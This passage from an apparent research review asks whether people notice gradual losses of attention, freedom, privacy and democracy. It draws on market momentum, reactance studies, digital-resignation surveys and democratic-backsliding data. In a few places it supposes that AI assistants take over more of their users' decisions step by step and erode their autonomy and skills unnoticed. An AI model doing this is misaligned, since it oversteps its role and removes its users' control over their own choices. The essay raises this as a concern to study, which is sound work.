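### The attention threshold and its rivals

Da and colleagues explain the result with a model in which some investors process news late if it is smaller than a threshold *k*. Suppose *k* is $1 and a company's true value drops by 50 cents on each of twenty days. These investors don't react to any of the drops at the time, so the price falls further when they catch up. They would have reacted to a single $10 drop immediately. This resembles Luce's chain of coffee cups, except that the investors eventually add up the steps.

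If inattention is the cause, the effect should be stronger for shares that fewer people watch closely. Da and colleagues compared the gap in momentum profits between continuous and discrete news for several signs of attention:

| Sign of attention | Gap where attention is low | Gap where attention is high |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company that institutions own | 8.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Concentration of institutional owners | 11.2 points | 5.4 points |
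| Size of the company | 7.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Number of analysts | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Number of news articles | 5.9 points | 3.8 points |

All five comparisons have results in the expected direction. The last does not prove that press coverage speeds up the reaction, because it is statistically significant only after an adjustment for risk and because journalists choose which companies to cover.

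The disposition effect is a serious alternative explanation because it also predicts slow price changes. If investors hold on to losing shares in the hope of recovery, bad news takes longer to push the price down, even when everyone has noticed it. But analysts, who forecast earnings and need not own the shares, also made larger errors after gradual news. After the year of gradual news, investors also placed more buy orders than sell orders for past winners and the reverse for past losers, the opposite of what the disposition effect predicts.

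Thin trading explains part of the result in older data. Some shares hardly trade, so their prices do not change on many days. When Da and colleagues accounted for such days, the gap shrank from 8.0 to 4.8 points over the whole period but barely changed for the years since 1980.

Another difficulty is that ID counts price changes, not pieces of news. A fund that sells a large holding in small lots could push a price down day after day even if investors had overlooked no news. Da and colleagues partly meet this objection with a version of ID that counts analysts' upward and downward revisions to earnings forecasts. It produced an even larger gap, of 10.9 points.

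*Frog in the Factor Pan*, a later student thesis, found the same pattern in the momentum of factors, which are traits, such as small size, that many shares have in common. A research brief in UCLA Anderson Review describes another later study, of international data, in which ID was lower in rising markets and in calm ones, so small pieces of news may be most common when markets are doing well.

### A correction that citizens do not get

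Nobody knows the true value of a share, but later prices provide a check that most other research on slow change lacks. If a price drifts the same way for months and does not reverse, investors probably reacted too little at first. Market studies can detect this late response among thousands of people, many of them professionals with a lot of money at stake. Incentives and expertise evidently do not prevent it, though the delay seems to last for months rather than decades. We cannot tell from prices what any individual investor noticed, because each price combines the decisions of all of them.

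The correction also depends on features that politics mostly lacks. An investor who spots a company's decline early can benefit from other people's slowness by selling while the price is still too high. A few well-funded traders can move the price by themselves. A citizen who notices early that the courts are weakening cannot sell their stake in them, except perhaps by emigrating, and usually has to persuade many others before anything changes.

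Some prices partly reflect the quality of institutions. Investors who lend to a government care whether its courts enforce debts, so they may demand higher interest when those courts deteriorate. But courts can protect lenders while failing protesters, and the interest rate would then stay low.

Personal autonomy doesn't have even an indirect price of this kind. The monthly fee for an AI assistant depends on what the service costs to run and what customers will pay for it, not on how much control they give up. If people can no longer manage without the assistant, they may be willing to pay more. The price would then rise as their autonomy fell, and an observer who took it as a measure of how well the assistant served them would be wrong.

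## Experiments and surveys on lost freedom: resistance, acceptance and resignation

A customer who pays more each year for an AI assistant they can no longer manage without may resent this dependence, may have come to prefer it, or may still dislike it but have stopped looking for a way out. Psychologists have studied such responses mostly with announced restrictions, such as smoking bans. The best evidence on freedoms that wear away without an announcement comes from research on online privacy.

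### Reactance

In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the theory of reactance, the urge to restore a threatened or lost freedom. One sign of reactance is that the forbidden option becomes more attractive. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not have it as a gift and would have to choose another.

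In Brehm's theory, an option counts as a freedom only if people know about it and feel able to use it. When they lose a freedom, they may do what is forbidden. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American college students who drank more after a rise in the drinking age from 18 to 21 made them underage. People may also encourage others to break the rule, or become hostile to whoever imposed it.

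Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the freedom matters more and the threat to it is more severe. He also expected it to grow with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but few researchers have tested this, and their results conflict.

Much of the later evidence comes from research on persuasion. The standard experiment compares a message full of words like "must" and "should" with one that uses "perhaps" and "maybe", and the forceful version consistently arouses more reactance. People evidently resist pressure they can recognise, but these experiments don't show whether they also resist losing a freedom that nobody openly threatens.

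### From resistance to helplessness

In 1975 Camille Wortman and Brehm proposed that people who expect to control an outcome respond to their first failures with anger and extra effort, but give up once repeated failure convinces them that nothing they do matters.

This giving up resembles learned helplessness, which psychologists first reported in dogs given electric shocks they could not escape. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested for it in college students. Some students heard an unpleasant noise they could not stop, or worked on unsolvable problems. They then did worse than other students at escaping a noise or solving anagrams, although both were now possible.

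Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, who had worked on the original dog experiments, reversed part of the theory in 2016 after research on rats' brains. They now think passivity is the default response to prolonged distress, and that animals have to learn that they have control. If people are similar, never having seen resistance work could be enough to make citizens passive, even if they had never tried to resist and failed.

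In *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, Mikulincer (1988) tested Wortman and Brehm's account by giving students one unsolvable problem, four or none. After one, students who tended to blame themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than those who blamed outside causes, and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse than the others. The shift from resistance to helplessness depended on whether students tended to blame themselves. Citizens whose courts are weakening mostly blame the government, so they may be slower to feel helpless than people who keep failing at puzzles. The sociologist Peggy Thoits describes the experimental evidence as inconsistent on whether uncontrollable stress makes people give up or try harder.

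### Bans that are certain and bans that are not

Other research suggests that people often rationalise a restriction, meaning that they talk themselves into liking it. To reconcile this with reactance, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons proposed that people rationalise a restriction that is certain and permanent, but resist one that they might still escape.

In their first study, 76 students read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group also read that the government had decided to lower them and the law would definitely take effect. Another read that the law would take effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those told the law was certain liked lower limits more (*p* = 0.04), and those told it was probable liked them less (*p* = 0.06). Both effects appeared among students who drove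 often, but not among those who rarely drove and so had little to lose.

The students might have reasoned that a law nobody was blocking must be a good one. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain, those who read about the American ban cared less about using a phone while driving than those who read about the Indian one. When it was only likely, they cared more. The texts were otherwise the same, so the difference presumably arose because the American ban would affect the participants themselves.

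The second study has a statistical problem, however. Its published *p*-values for comparisons of two groups match a test with three degrees of freedom, which is the number for comparing four groups at once, while a comparison of two groups normally has one. With one degree of freedom, the differences between the American and Indian versions remain significant. But the *p*-value for the difference between an American ban that was certain and no ban rises from 0.02 to about 0.06, and the one for a very likely ban and no ban rises from 0.04 to about 0.10. With about 32 people in each group, these results needed repeating.

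Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and related findings have not held up well. *When Your World Must Be Defended* (Cutright, Wu and colleagues, 2011), whose authors include Kay and Fitzsimons, examines how people defend their social system through the products they choose. A 2019 attempt to replicate one of its results, with 497 participants, found no sign of the predicted effect.

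Rationalisation research also draws on cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the theory's classic experiments with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. The theory predicts that people who choose to write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more than people who have little choice, but the difference was not significant. This result casts more doubt on the experimental method than on the idea that people come to accept bans.

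### Before and after a change takes effect

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for rationalisation outside the laboratory by surveying people just before and just after a change they expected. The sample sizes in the table come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

| Change | People questioned | What differed once it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles | 29 before, 50 after | People viewed the ban more favourably |
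| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios | 127 smokers before, 121 after | Smokers remembered having smoked less in those places |
| Donald Trump's first inauguration | 621 Americans, three times | Nearly twice as many became more positive about him as became more negative |

The inauguration study is the strongest, because Laurin published her analysis plan in advance and surveyed the same people each time. Attitudes improved even among people who disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration and said they had learned nothing new about him. The bottle study compared two small groups who had answered Facebook advertisements, one before the ban and one after, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

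The Ontario result bears most directly on unnoticed loss. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that all the smokers had already estimated how much of their smoking they did in the places that would soon be off limits. Those asked again just before the ban gave similar answers, while those asked just after it gave lower ones. The latter group may have been thinking of the past two days, when they had to smoke elsewhere. But if they had revised their memories, then within days they remembered the lost freedom as smaller than it was, a much faster change than forgetting from one generation to the next. Laurin could detect the change only because she had their earlier answers.

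*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) uses much larger samples, drawn from surveys of 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat-belt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). In the experiments, people in Britain and Germany considered measures such as a vaccine mandate or a tax on meat. Half were told the measure was about to start, and half that it had been in force for a year. People showed more reactance to planned measures than to existing ones.

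Granulo and colleagues explain this by a shift in attention. Before a measure starts, people think about what they will personally lose, and afterwards they think more about what society gains. Their experiments support this, but participants may also have assumed that a law that had lasted a year could not be too bad. All these measures had some public benefit, so the results may not extend to a restriction that benefits only the people who impose it.

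Opposition can also fade at different rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, while its ruling for same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less. *New Directions in Reactance Research* describes a study in which people who had to follow a healthy-eating goal for one week felt just as much reactance a week later, and some effects on their attitudes and behaviour lasted up to four months.

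### Freedom lost in small steps

All these restrictions had a name, and most had a starting date, but a freedom that disappears in small steps may never seem to be under threat. *We're all in this together*, a study of the pandemic, points out that reactance can occur even when a restriction is only implied. But people do have to recognise the restriction. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were too busy to deal with it. A company that lets its AI assistant make one more decision for its users will usually advertise the time they save, so users may not notice that they have lost a choice.

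Suppose a budgeting service at first leaves users twenty decisions, then takes over one each month. If reactance depends on the share of their remaining freedom that people lose, users lose 5% in the first month, 9% in the tenth (one of eleven) and half in the nineteenth. Any resistance should therefore come late, but by then users may no longer feel able to make the decisions themselves. In Brehm's theory, an option that people do not feel able to use is no longer a freedom, so losing it would cause no reactance.

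Anger could also build over several steps. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which one threat makes people more sensitive to the next. The spiral requires a first threat large enough to arouse reactance and a second that arrives before that reactance has faded. Small steps a year apart would probably meet neither condition. Some evidence suggests the opposite effect, in which people vent their reactance on one message and then resist the next less. A government could exploit this by making an outrageous proposal before the one it wants to pass.

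If Laurin and colleagues are right about certainty, people should also resist a step less when they first hear of it after it is complete. Users of an app usually discover a change after an update has installed it, which makes it look final. With political changes, people often have reason to see a restriction as avoidable, because a bill has to pass, a court may strike it down, and the opposition may promise to repeal it. On this reasoning, a slow loss of political freedom should meet more resistance than a slow loss of control to a product, at least while elections and courts can still reverse it.

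No published experiment appears to have taken the same freedom from one group all at once and from another in steps, so it is unknown how much resistance the gradual approach avoids.

### Acceptance and adaptive preferences

People who stop resisting may have changed what they want. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In this sense, a preference is adaptive if a person formed it because the alternatives were out of reach, without realising that this was the reason.

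The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise measuring welfare by how satisfied people are. Someone who has been poor or powerless for a long time may learn to want only what seems attainable, and then report little dissatisfaction. One of his examples is a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although the widows were more deprived. However, the widows may have had a lower standard for good health without caring less about it.

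An adaptive preference is hard to distinguish from a reasonable change of mind. A smoker who opposed a ban may discover that bars are nicer without smoke. If every preference people form after losing an option were suspect, nobody could sincerely come to approve of a restriction. Similarly, a person who says they no longer want to plan their own holidays may have lost interest because an AI system does it for them, or may have realised they never enjoyed it.

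Elster proposed reversibility as a test of whether people have learned a new preference or only adapted to their circumstances. What people have learned tends to stay with them, whereas someone who prefers the village while living there and the city while living in the city is probably adapting. Testing the holiday planner would mean handing the task back for a while to see whether the interest returns. They might refuse only because they had forgotten how to do it, so the test is imperfect.

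Asking people for their reasons is even less reliable. Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* describes how people invent beliefs and desires that would justify what they have done, and then often adopt them. Laurin's inauguration study offers somewhat better evidence. Attitudes improved within days among people who said they had learned nothing new, so new information is an unlikely explanation, though it could easily explain why people warm to a smoking ban over a year.

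### Privacy and digital resignation

A person who is resigned to a loss still wants what they have lost. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper tried to measure how many Americans feel this way about their personal data. In a telephone survey, they asked 1,506 adult internet users whether they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and whether they had come to accept that they had little control. They classed those who said yes to both as resigned.

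The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Has come to accept having little control | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| Wants control | 58% | 26% |
| Does not say so | 7% | 9% |

The study's best-known result, the 58% in the top left corner, is less informative than it seems. Since 84% wanted control and 65% accepted having little, at least 49% had to agree with both statements, and about 55% would have done so if the two answers were unrelated. Agreeing with both also does not prove that someone has given up, since a campaigner for stricter privacy laws might want control and accept that, for now, she has little.

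Researchers have long puzzled over why people say they value privacy and then give away their data. One explanation is that they don't really care. But 84% of the people in this survey said they wanted control, so that explanation can be true of most of them only if many were not being candid.

Marketers prefer another explanation, that people knowingly trade their data for benefits. The survey gives this some support, but less than marketers claim. Across three such trades, only 21% were on balance in favour, and 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. Yet 43% said they would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. Many of them had evidently not considered what they were giving up, since the share fell to 33% when interviewers said the supermarket might infer whether they bought low-fat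 food, and to 19% when they said it might infer their racial or ethnic background. The share could only fall, because those who had refused the basic offer were counted as refusing the rest.

Turow and colleagues argue that resignation explains such deals better, because 57% of those who accepted the discount were resigned, but 58% of the whole sample was resigned too. The published shares imply that about 42% of resigned people took the offer, compared with 44% of everyone else. Among supporters of trade-offs, about 66% took it, compared with 37% of others. Support for trade-offs therefore helps predict who gives up their data, while resignation does not, as the researchers report.

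The Pew Research Center found similar feelings in a 2023 survey, in which 61% of Americans doubted that anything they did to manage their online privacy would make much difference.

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, named the condition digital resignation. They argued that it is a rational response to surveillance and that companies encourage this resignation through their routine practices. A company can mislead people without trying to persuade them of anything, for example by using the term "privacy policy". In the 2015 survey, 65% did not know that a website with such a policy may still share their information without permission.

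### What Facebook users did

In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) recorded what people did about privacy instead of relying on what they said in surveys. From November 2005 to May 2011, they repeatedly collected the information that 5,076 early Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon University showed to strangers in the university's network.

For several years, these users hid more and more of their information. This suggests that they cared about privacy, although many were students at the start and may have become more careful as they grew older and looked for jobs. Between 2009 and 2010, however, public sharing of several kinds of information rose significantly, which Stutzman and colleagues attribute to changes in Facebook's interface and default settings. By May 2011, most kinds of information were still more visible than before those changes. In an announcement from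 Carnegie Mellon University, Acquisti said that people try to control their information while the network keeps changing.

Meanwhile, the users revealed more to their friends on Facebook, and therefore also to Facebook itself, to outside apps and, indirectly, to advertisers. The evidence for this is qualitative, because the researchers could see only public profiles. The researchers suggest that detailed privacy settings may have made users feel in control and drawn their attention to other people on the site and away from the companies. If so, they resisted one loss of privacy while partly missing another. An AI assistant with many settings could have a similar effect if users can adjust its tone and reminders but not how many decisions it makes for them.

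The early Facebook users were a narrow group, and their behaviour does not show how resigned they felt. But together with the surveys, it suggests that no single explanation accounts for how people respond to losing privacy. Some people accept the loss as a trade, many dislike it but feel unable to stop it, and many in both groups know little about the details.

Digital resignation is poor evidence that people overlook gradual decline, because people who are resigned to a loss have noticed it. They may not know which companies hold which data about them, but they know they have less control than they want. A society resigned in this way could lose a great deal without much protest, and an observer might wrongly conclude that nobody had noticed.

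More publicity might not help such people much, because in the 2015 survey those who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. They lack a reason to think resistance could succeed. Laurin and colleagues speculated in 2012 that the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East had gained strength when people saw similar regimes fall and realised their own might not be permanent. Their two small studies cannot establish that, but it would explain how a population that had seemed content for decades could turn against its government within weeks.

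## Surveys and expert ratings: do citizens see democratic backsliding?

To find out whether people who put up with a worsening government have noticed the change, political scientists ask citizens and specialists to rate the same institutions. They also run experiments on how voters react to a violation they know about.

In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) defines backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of the institutions that sustain a democracy. Since the Cold War, blatant election-day fraud and some kinds of coup have become less common, while executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power, has become more common. These leaders usually act in steps and often through laws that parliament has passed.

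Poland went through such a process after the Law and Justice party (PiS) won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. Within months, President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in five judges the outgoing parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, and the new parliament chose five others. In January 2016 a new law let a government minister appoint the heads of the public broadcasters. In 2017 parliament gave itself the power to choose most members of the council that nominates judges. In 2018 a lower retirement age forced out about a third of the Supreme Court's judges, until the EU's top court intervened. In 2020 another law made it easier to punish judges who questioned these changes.

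Each of these steps happened on a known date and drew loud opposition, but several also had an innocent explanation. For example, the outgoing parliament had improperly filled two of the five tribunal seats, so PiS could present its own appointments as a correction.

### How experts rate a democracy

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project draws on about 4,200 experts. As Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, these experts mostly answer narrow questions, such as how much a government harasses journalists, on scales with a written definition for each point. A statistical model then adjusts for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are.

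V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: voting rights, elected officials, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. It is the average of two figures, one that adds the components up and one that multiplies them. If a country slips from 0.9 to 0.8 on all five, the additive figure falls by the same amount, but the product falls from 0.59 to 0.33, so the index drops from about 0.75 to 0.56. Small losses across several components are therefore clearly visible in the index, which helps in tracking a gradual decline.

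Since 2017, Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, has asked both political scientists and a sample of the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100.

### Do the experts' standards drift?

Experts' standards may also shift. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, started a dispute by testing for global backsliding with measures that require little judgment. They found that ruling parties lose elections about as often as they did around 2000, and leaders evade term limits no more often. More journalists are in jail, but fewer are murdered. Expert ratings, however, have declined modestly over the past decade.

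Little and Meng offer two explanations. Leaders may now use subtler methods that such facts do not reveal, or experts may have become stricter, perhaps because the news is full of stories about dying democracies. In the second case,

measured change = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert among lenient ones, but it assumes that each expert's standard stays the same over time. If all the experts become stricter together, a country's scores can fall even if its democracy hasn't declined. Adaptation would cause the opposite error, since experts who had grown used to abuses would rate them too leniently and understate a real decline.

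Knutsen and colleagues reply that general pessimism among experts should lower scores everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and did not clearly change in more than 100. They also checked whether experts had lowered their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any since 2019, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. This second test is weak because experts who applied a stricter standard to new years but left their old scores alone would produce the false decline that Little and Meng suspect.

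*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. Half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means a worse trend, they gave their country 0.31 on average and the others gave 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same question did significantly lower experts' ratings of their country's restaurants (0.63 against 0.71). The two effects are similar enough that the experiment cannot rule out a small bias in the democracy ratings. It also tested only one survey question, which is a weaker source of pessimism than years of headlines.

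The truth probably lies between the two positions. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict what the expert indices should show, and found that backsliding began later and was smaller than some of those indices suggest. The dispute is about the world average. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng agree with their critics that some countries are backsliding.

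### Americans and their experts

According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), the experts' average rating stayed between 60 and 70 throughout Donald Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency, then fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025. The figures for later dates come from Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), except the September 2025 figures for the parties, which come from Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025).

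| Survey | Experts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (experts: November; parties: average for the year) | 67 | 62 | 56 |
| September 2025 | 54 | 44 | 59 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 | 45 | 64 |
| July 2026 | 60 | 50 | 59 |

Between 2024 and September 2025, experts lowered their rating of US democracy by 13 points and Democrats by about 18, while Republicans raised theirs by 2 or 3. The simple average of the two parties fell by about 8 points, so the public as a whole did register the change, although the average obscures the partisan split. In July 2026 the public's average rating was 52, lower than the experts' 60, which suggests that the public had noticed at least some decline. Another survey that year found 67% of adults concerned about leaders pressuring election officials (Maese and Jones 2026, *Election Concerns Run High Ahead of 2026 Midterms*).

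The experts are not neutral either. American political scientists lean towards the Democrats, and Bright Line Watch adjusts their forecasts because past ones were too pessimistic. But other assessments reach similar conclusions. Schmitz (2026), in *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*, describes an international institute's report that puts American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement.

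Party loyalty also affects what people think has gone wrong. The share of Republicans who said that American elections are free of pervasive fraud fell from 50% in February 2025 to 25% in July 2026, as Trump kept alleging fraud. The share among experts was 81%, so these Republicans perceived a decline that experts don't recognise. In states where their own party had tried to redraw electoral districts in its favour, 80% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans considered their state's districts fair, compared with 33% and 48% in states where the other party had tried it.

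Democrats remember American democracy in 2024 as worse than they rated it at the time. In July 2026, they rated it at 50 for the present and 52 for 2024, but in 2024 itself Democrats had rated it at 62. A survey done only in 2026 would therefore have shown almost no decline, although the ratings given at the time fell by 12 points. A general lowering of standards cannot explain this, because it should make all earlier years look better in retrospect, as 2017 did (63, against 56 at the time). Bright Line Watch suspects that Trump's victory in November 2024 made Democrats remember the whole year as worse. The surveys questioned different people each time, so a change in who calls themselves a Democrat may also have contributed.

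All this evidence concerns a fast decline. Experts lowered the country's rating by 12 points in about three months, and nobody knows whether Democrats would have reacted as clearly to a loss of one point a year.

### Unpopular acts, popular leaders

Polls from three other countries show people noticing and disliking particular acts. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, collected them.

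| Act | Public opinion of it | Leader or party before | During the dispute | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson suspends the British Parliament, 2019 | 30% for, 46% against | Net approval −7 | −18 | +2 |
| Turkey's electoral council annuls the opposition's win in Istanbul, 2019 | Against, by a margin of 36 points | Erdoğan's net approval −2.2 | −6.6 | +1.3 |
| PiS lets a near-total abortion ban advance in Poland, 2016 | 11% wanted stricter rules | Party support about 40% | 35% | 38% |

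The leaders then backed down in all three cases. Johnson accepted a court ruling against him, Erdoğan let the opposition candidate who won the rerun take office, and PiS dropped the bill. Their popularity recovered, and in Britain and Turkey it ended higher than before.

Johnson also agreed a Brexit deal with the EU that October, which alone could explain his recovery. Erdoğan's approval had already dropped in April, before the council annulled the result in May. An abortion ban is also a doubtful example of an attack on democratic institutions. Still, given the polls, the public's failure to notice is probably not why these leaders escaped lasting damage.

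### Voters who know about a violation

In 2020 Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik reported an experiment in which Americans chose between pairs of invented candidates. Some candidates held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. On average, these candidates lost 11.7% of their vote as a result. They lost only about 3.5% when the two candidates differed in party and policy as real opponents usually do. The position was shown on the screen, so respondents who voted for these candidates could notice it, and most apparently cared more about other things.

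Suthan Krishnarajan proposed a different explanation in 2023. In experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, people tended to call an undemocratic act democratic when it served a policy they liked, and a democratic act undemocratic when they disliked its result. Such voters don't knowingly sacrifice democracy, because they don't think the act violates it. They know what the politician did but misjudge whether it was democratic, so their mistake differs from failing to notice a colour change.

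Other research suggests that this bias is limited. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) cites work by Kristian Frederiksen in which people could still recognise undemocratic behaviour by politicians they agreed with, but this often didn't change their vote.

### Two models in which small steps succeed

Grillo and Prato set out to explain how an attack on democracy could make a leader more popular with people who oppose it. In their model, a leader first challenges a democratic norm and then either presses on or partly retreats. Between the two moves, voters form a reference point, which is the outcome they now expect. For a voter who is indifferent to the leader's policies, satisfaction is

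*v* = −*d* + η · (*e* − *d*)

Here *d* is the damage done to democracy, *e* is the damage she expected after the challenge, and η is the weight she gives to relief or disappointment. If the leader never issues a challenge, *v* is 0.

Suppose pressing on causes damage of 1, retreating still causes 0.3, she expected 0.8 on average, and η is 1. If the leader retreats, *v* = −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so she is happier with him than if he had left democracy alone. If he presses on, *v* = −1 − 0.2 = −1.2.

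This voter notices everything and dislikes all of it, but her standard still drops because she fears the worst. It can drop within days, whereas the adaptation level in Helson's theory follows past experience. The leader's tactic works only if she is unsure what he will do. Had she known that he would retreat, she would have expected damage of 0.3, and *v* would be −0.3. Grillo and Prato therefore expect more such challenges where parties lack firm programmes and their leaders are hard to predict.

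Caterina Chiopris, Monika Nalepa and Georg Vanberg assume that voters do not know an incumbent's aims. A would-be autocrat can begin with measures that an ordinary politician might also take, such as reforming media law. Voters who like the government's policies have good reason to keep it in office until they are fairly sure it is dangerous, and by then it may be too late to vote it out.

A simple calculation, which is not taken from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose voters think there is a 10% chance that the incumbent is a would-be autocrat, and will remove him once that chance passes 50%. A would-be autocrat takes each mild step with a probability of 90%, and an ordinary politician with a probability of 60%. Each step then multiplies the odds that he is an autocrat by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after *n* steps they are

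1.5^*n* / 9

The chance that he is an autocrat is 14% after one step, 46% after five and 56% after six. If he has taken control of the election commission by the fifth step, voters become suspicious too late. If his first step had been fifty times as likely from an autocrat as from an ordinary politician, the chance would have risen to 85% immediately.

These voters see every step, remember it and draw the correct conclusion from it, and their standards do not adapt. Six steps over twenty years therefore make them as suspicious as six in one year. Long gaps between steps would matter a great deal if their standards adapted or their memories faded. If they forgot each step before the next, their suspicion would never exceed 14%.

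### Testing the order of the steps

The two models imply different tactics. A leader has a reason to start mildly if voters are unsure of his aims, but if they judge him by their expectations, they may reward him for starting harshly and then easing off. Yeung tested both orders on 4,234 American adults in January 2024. Each participant imagined a governor who shared their party and policy views and took six actions, three months apart. After each action, participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

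Three groups read about the same six violations of democratic norms, which ranged from barring election officials from taking money from non-partisan charities (the mildest, according to an earlier survey) to proposing to abolish a bipartisan election commission (the worst). One group read them in order of increasing severity, one in order of decreasing severity and one in an irregular order. A fourth group read about a governor who was controversial but broke no democratic norms.

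Most respondents eventually voted to remove the governor who violated democratic norms, even though he was on their side. If they had voted only once, many would have appeared tolerant of undemocratic behaviour when they were only waiting for more evidence. Starting mildly still helped the governor, since respondents took longer to remove him when the worst act came last than when it came first.

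That result does not show that mild beginnings dull people's judgment. Voters with a fixed standard, who vote for removal at the first act they find intolerable, would behave in much the same way:

| Acts the voter finds intolerable | Removal when severity falls | Irregular order | When severity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst | After act 1 | After act 5 | After act 6 |
| The two worst | After act 1 | After act 3 | After act 5 |
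| The three worst | After act 1 | After act 1 | After act 4 |

The irregular order is harder to explain this way. Under most fixed standards, respondents should remove the governor earlier in the irregular order than in the rising one, but Yeung found that the irregular order could protect a governor about as well. Perhaps many respondents objected strongly only to the worst act, which comes fifth in the irregular order and sixth in the rising one.

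The experiment isn't a fair test of Grillo and Prato's model, because the governor whose violations became milder never retreated. It also varies the order of small steps but doesn't compare them with a single large step. As with other lost freedoms, no published experiment appears to have made that comparison. Respondents read about all six acts within minutes, so they had no time to forget the early ones.

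### Why the response is weak

No study measures exactly how much each cause contributes to the weak response to backsliding, but the experiments allow a rough ranking. In Graham and Svolik's study, where failure to notice can explain little, realistic differences in party and policy reduced the punishment for an undemocratic position by about 70%. Loyalty to a party and its policies is therefore probably the main reason voters respond weakly to violations they know about. Judging by Yeung's respondents, uncertainty about a leader's aims mostly delays the response.

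Failure to notice could matter more for technical changes whose effects come later. Clayton's research at Stanford University found that citizens are poor at anticipating power grabs, which may help politicians get away with preparing them. A new rule on who reviews the counting of votes is public and may make the news, but its importance is hard to judge until someone uses it to overturn a result. The experiments provide little evidence of how many such changes voters miss, because researchers told every respondent what had happened. A survey could ask people which of ten recent changes to their country's institutions they had heard of, and include two that never took place to identify respondents who say yes to everything.

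Voters who notice a violation, recognise it as one and want to punish it still need a way to do so. Only 19 American states allow voters to recall state officials. Elsewhere people must wait for the next election, and some may have resigned themselves by then. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, argue that gradual abuses also divide and disorient the opposition, so there may be no united alternative to vote for. Turkish voters punished the ruling party in Istanbul in 2019 but re-elected Erdoğan at the next presidential election. Polish voters re-elected Duda in 2020, after nearly five years of well-publicised attacks on the courts. Three years later, they voted PiS out of government on a record turnout.

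## Studies of AI users: do people notice lost control or skill?

Voters can read about a new vote-counting rule in the news, but nobody announces it when a person leaves more and more of their own decisions to an AI system, or slowly loses a skill because the system now does the work. To show that a person has missed such a loss, researchers need a record of what the person did or could do, the person's own estimate of it, and their reaction on learning the truth. Almost no study has all three, and most of the relevant studies date from 2026.

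### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

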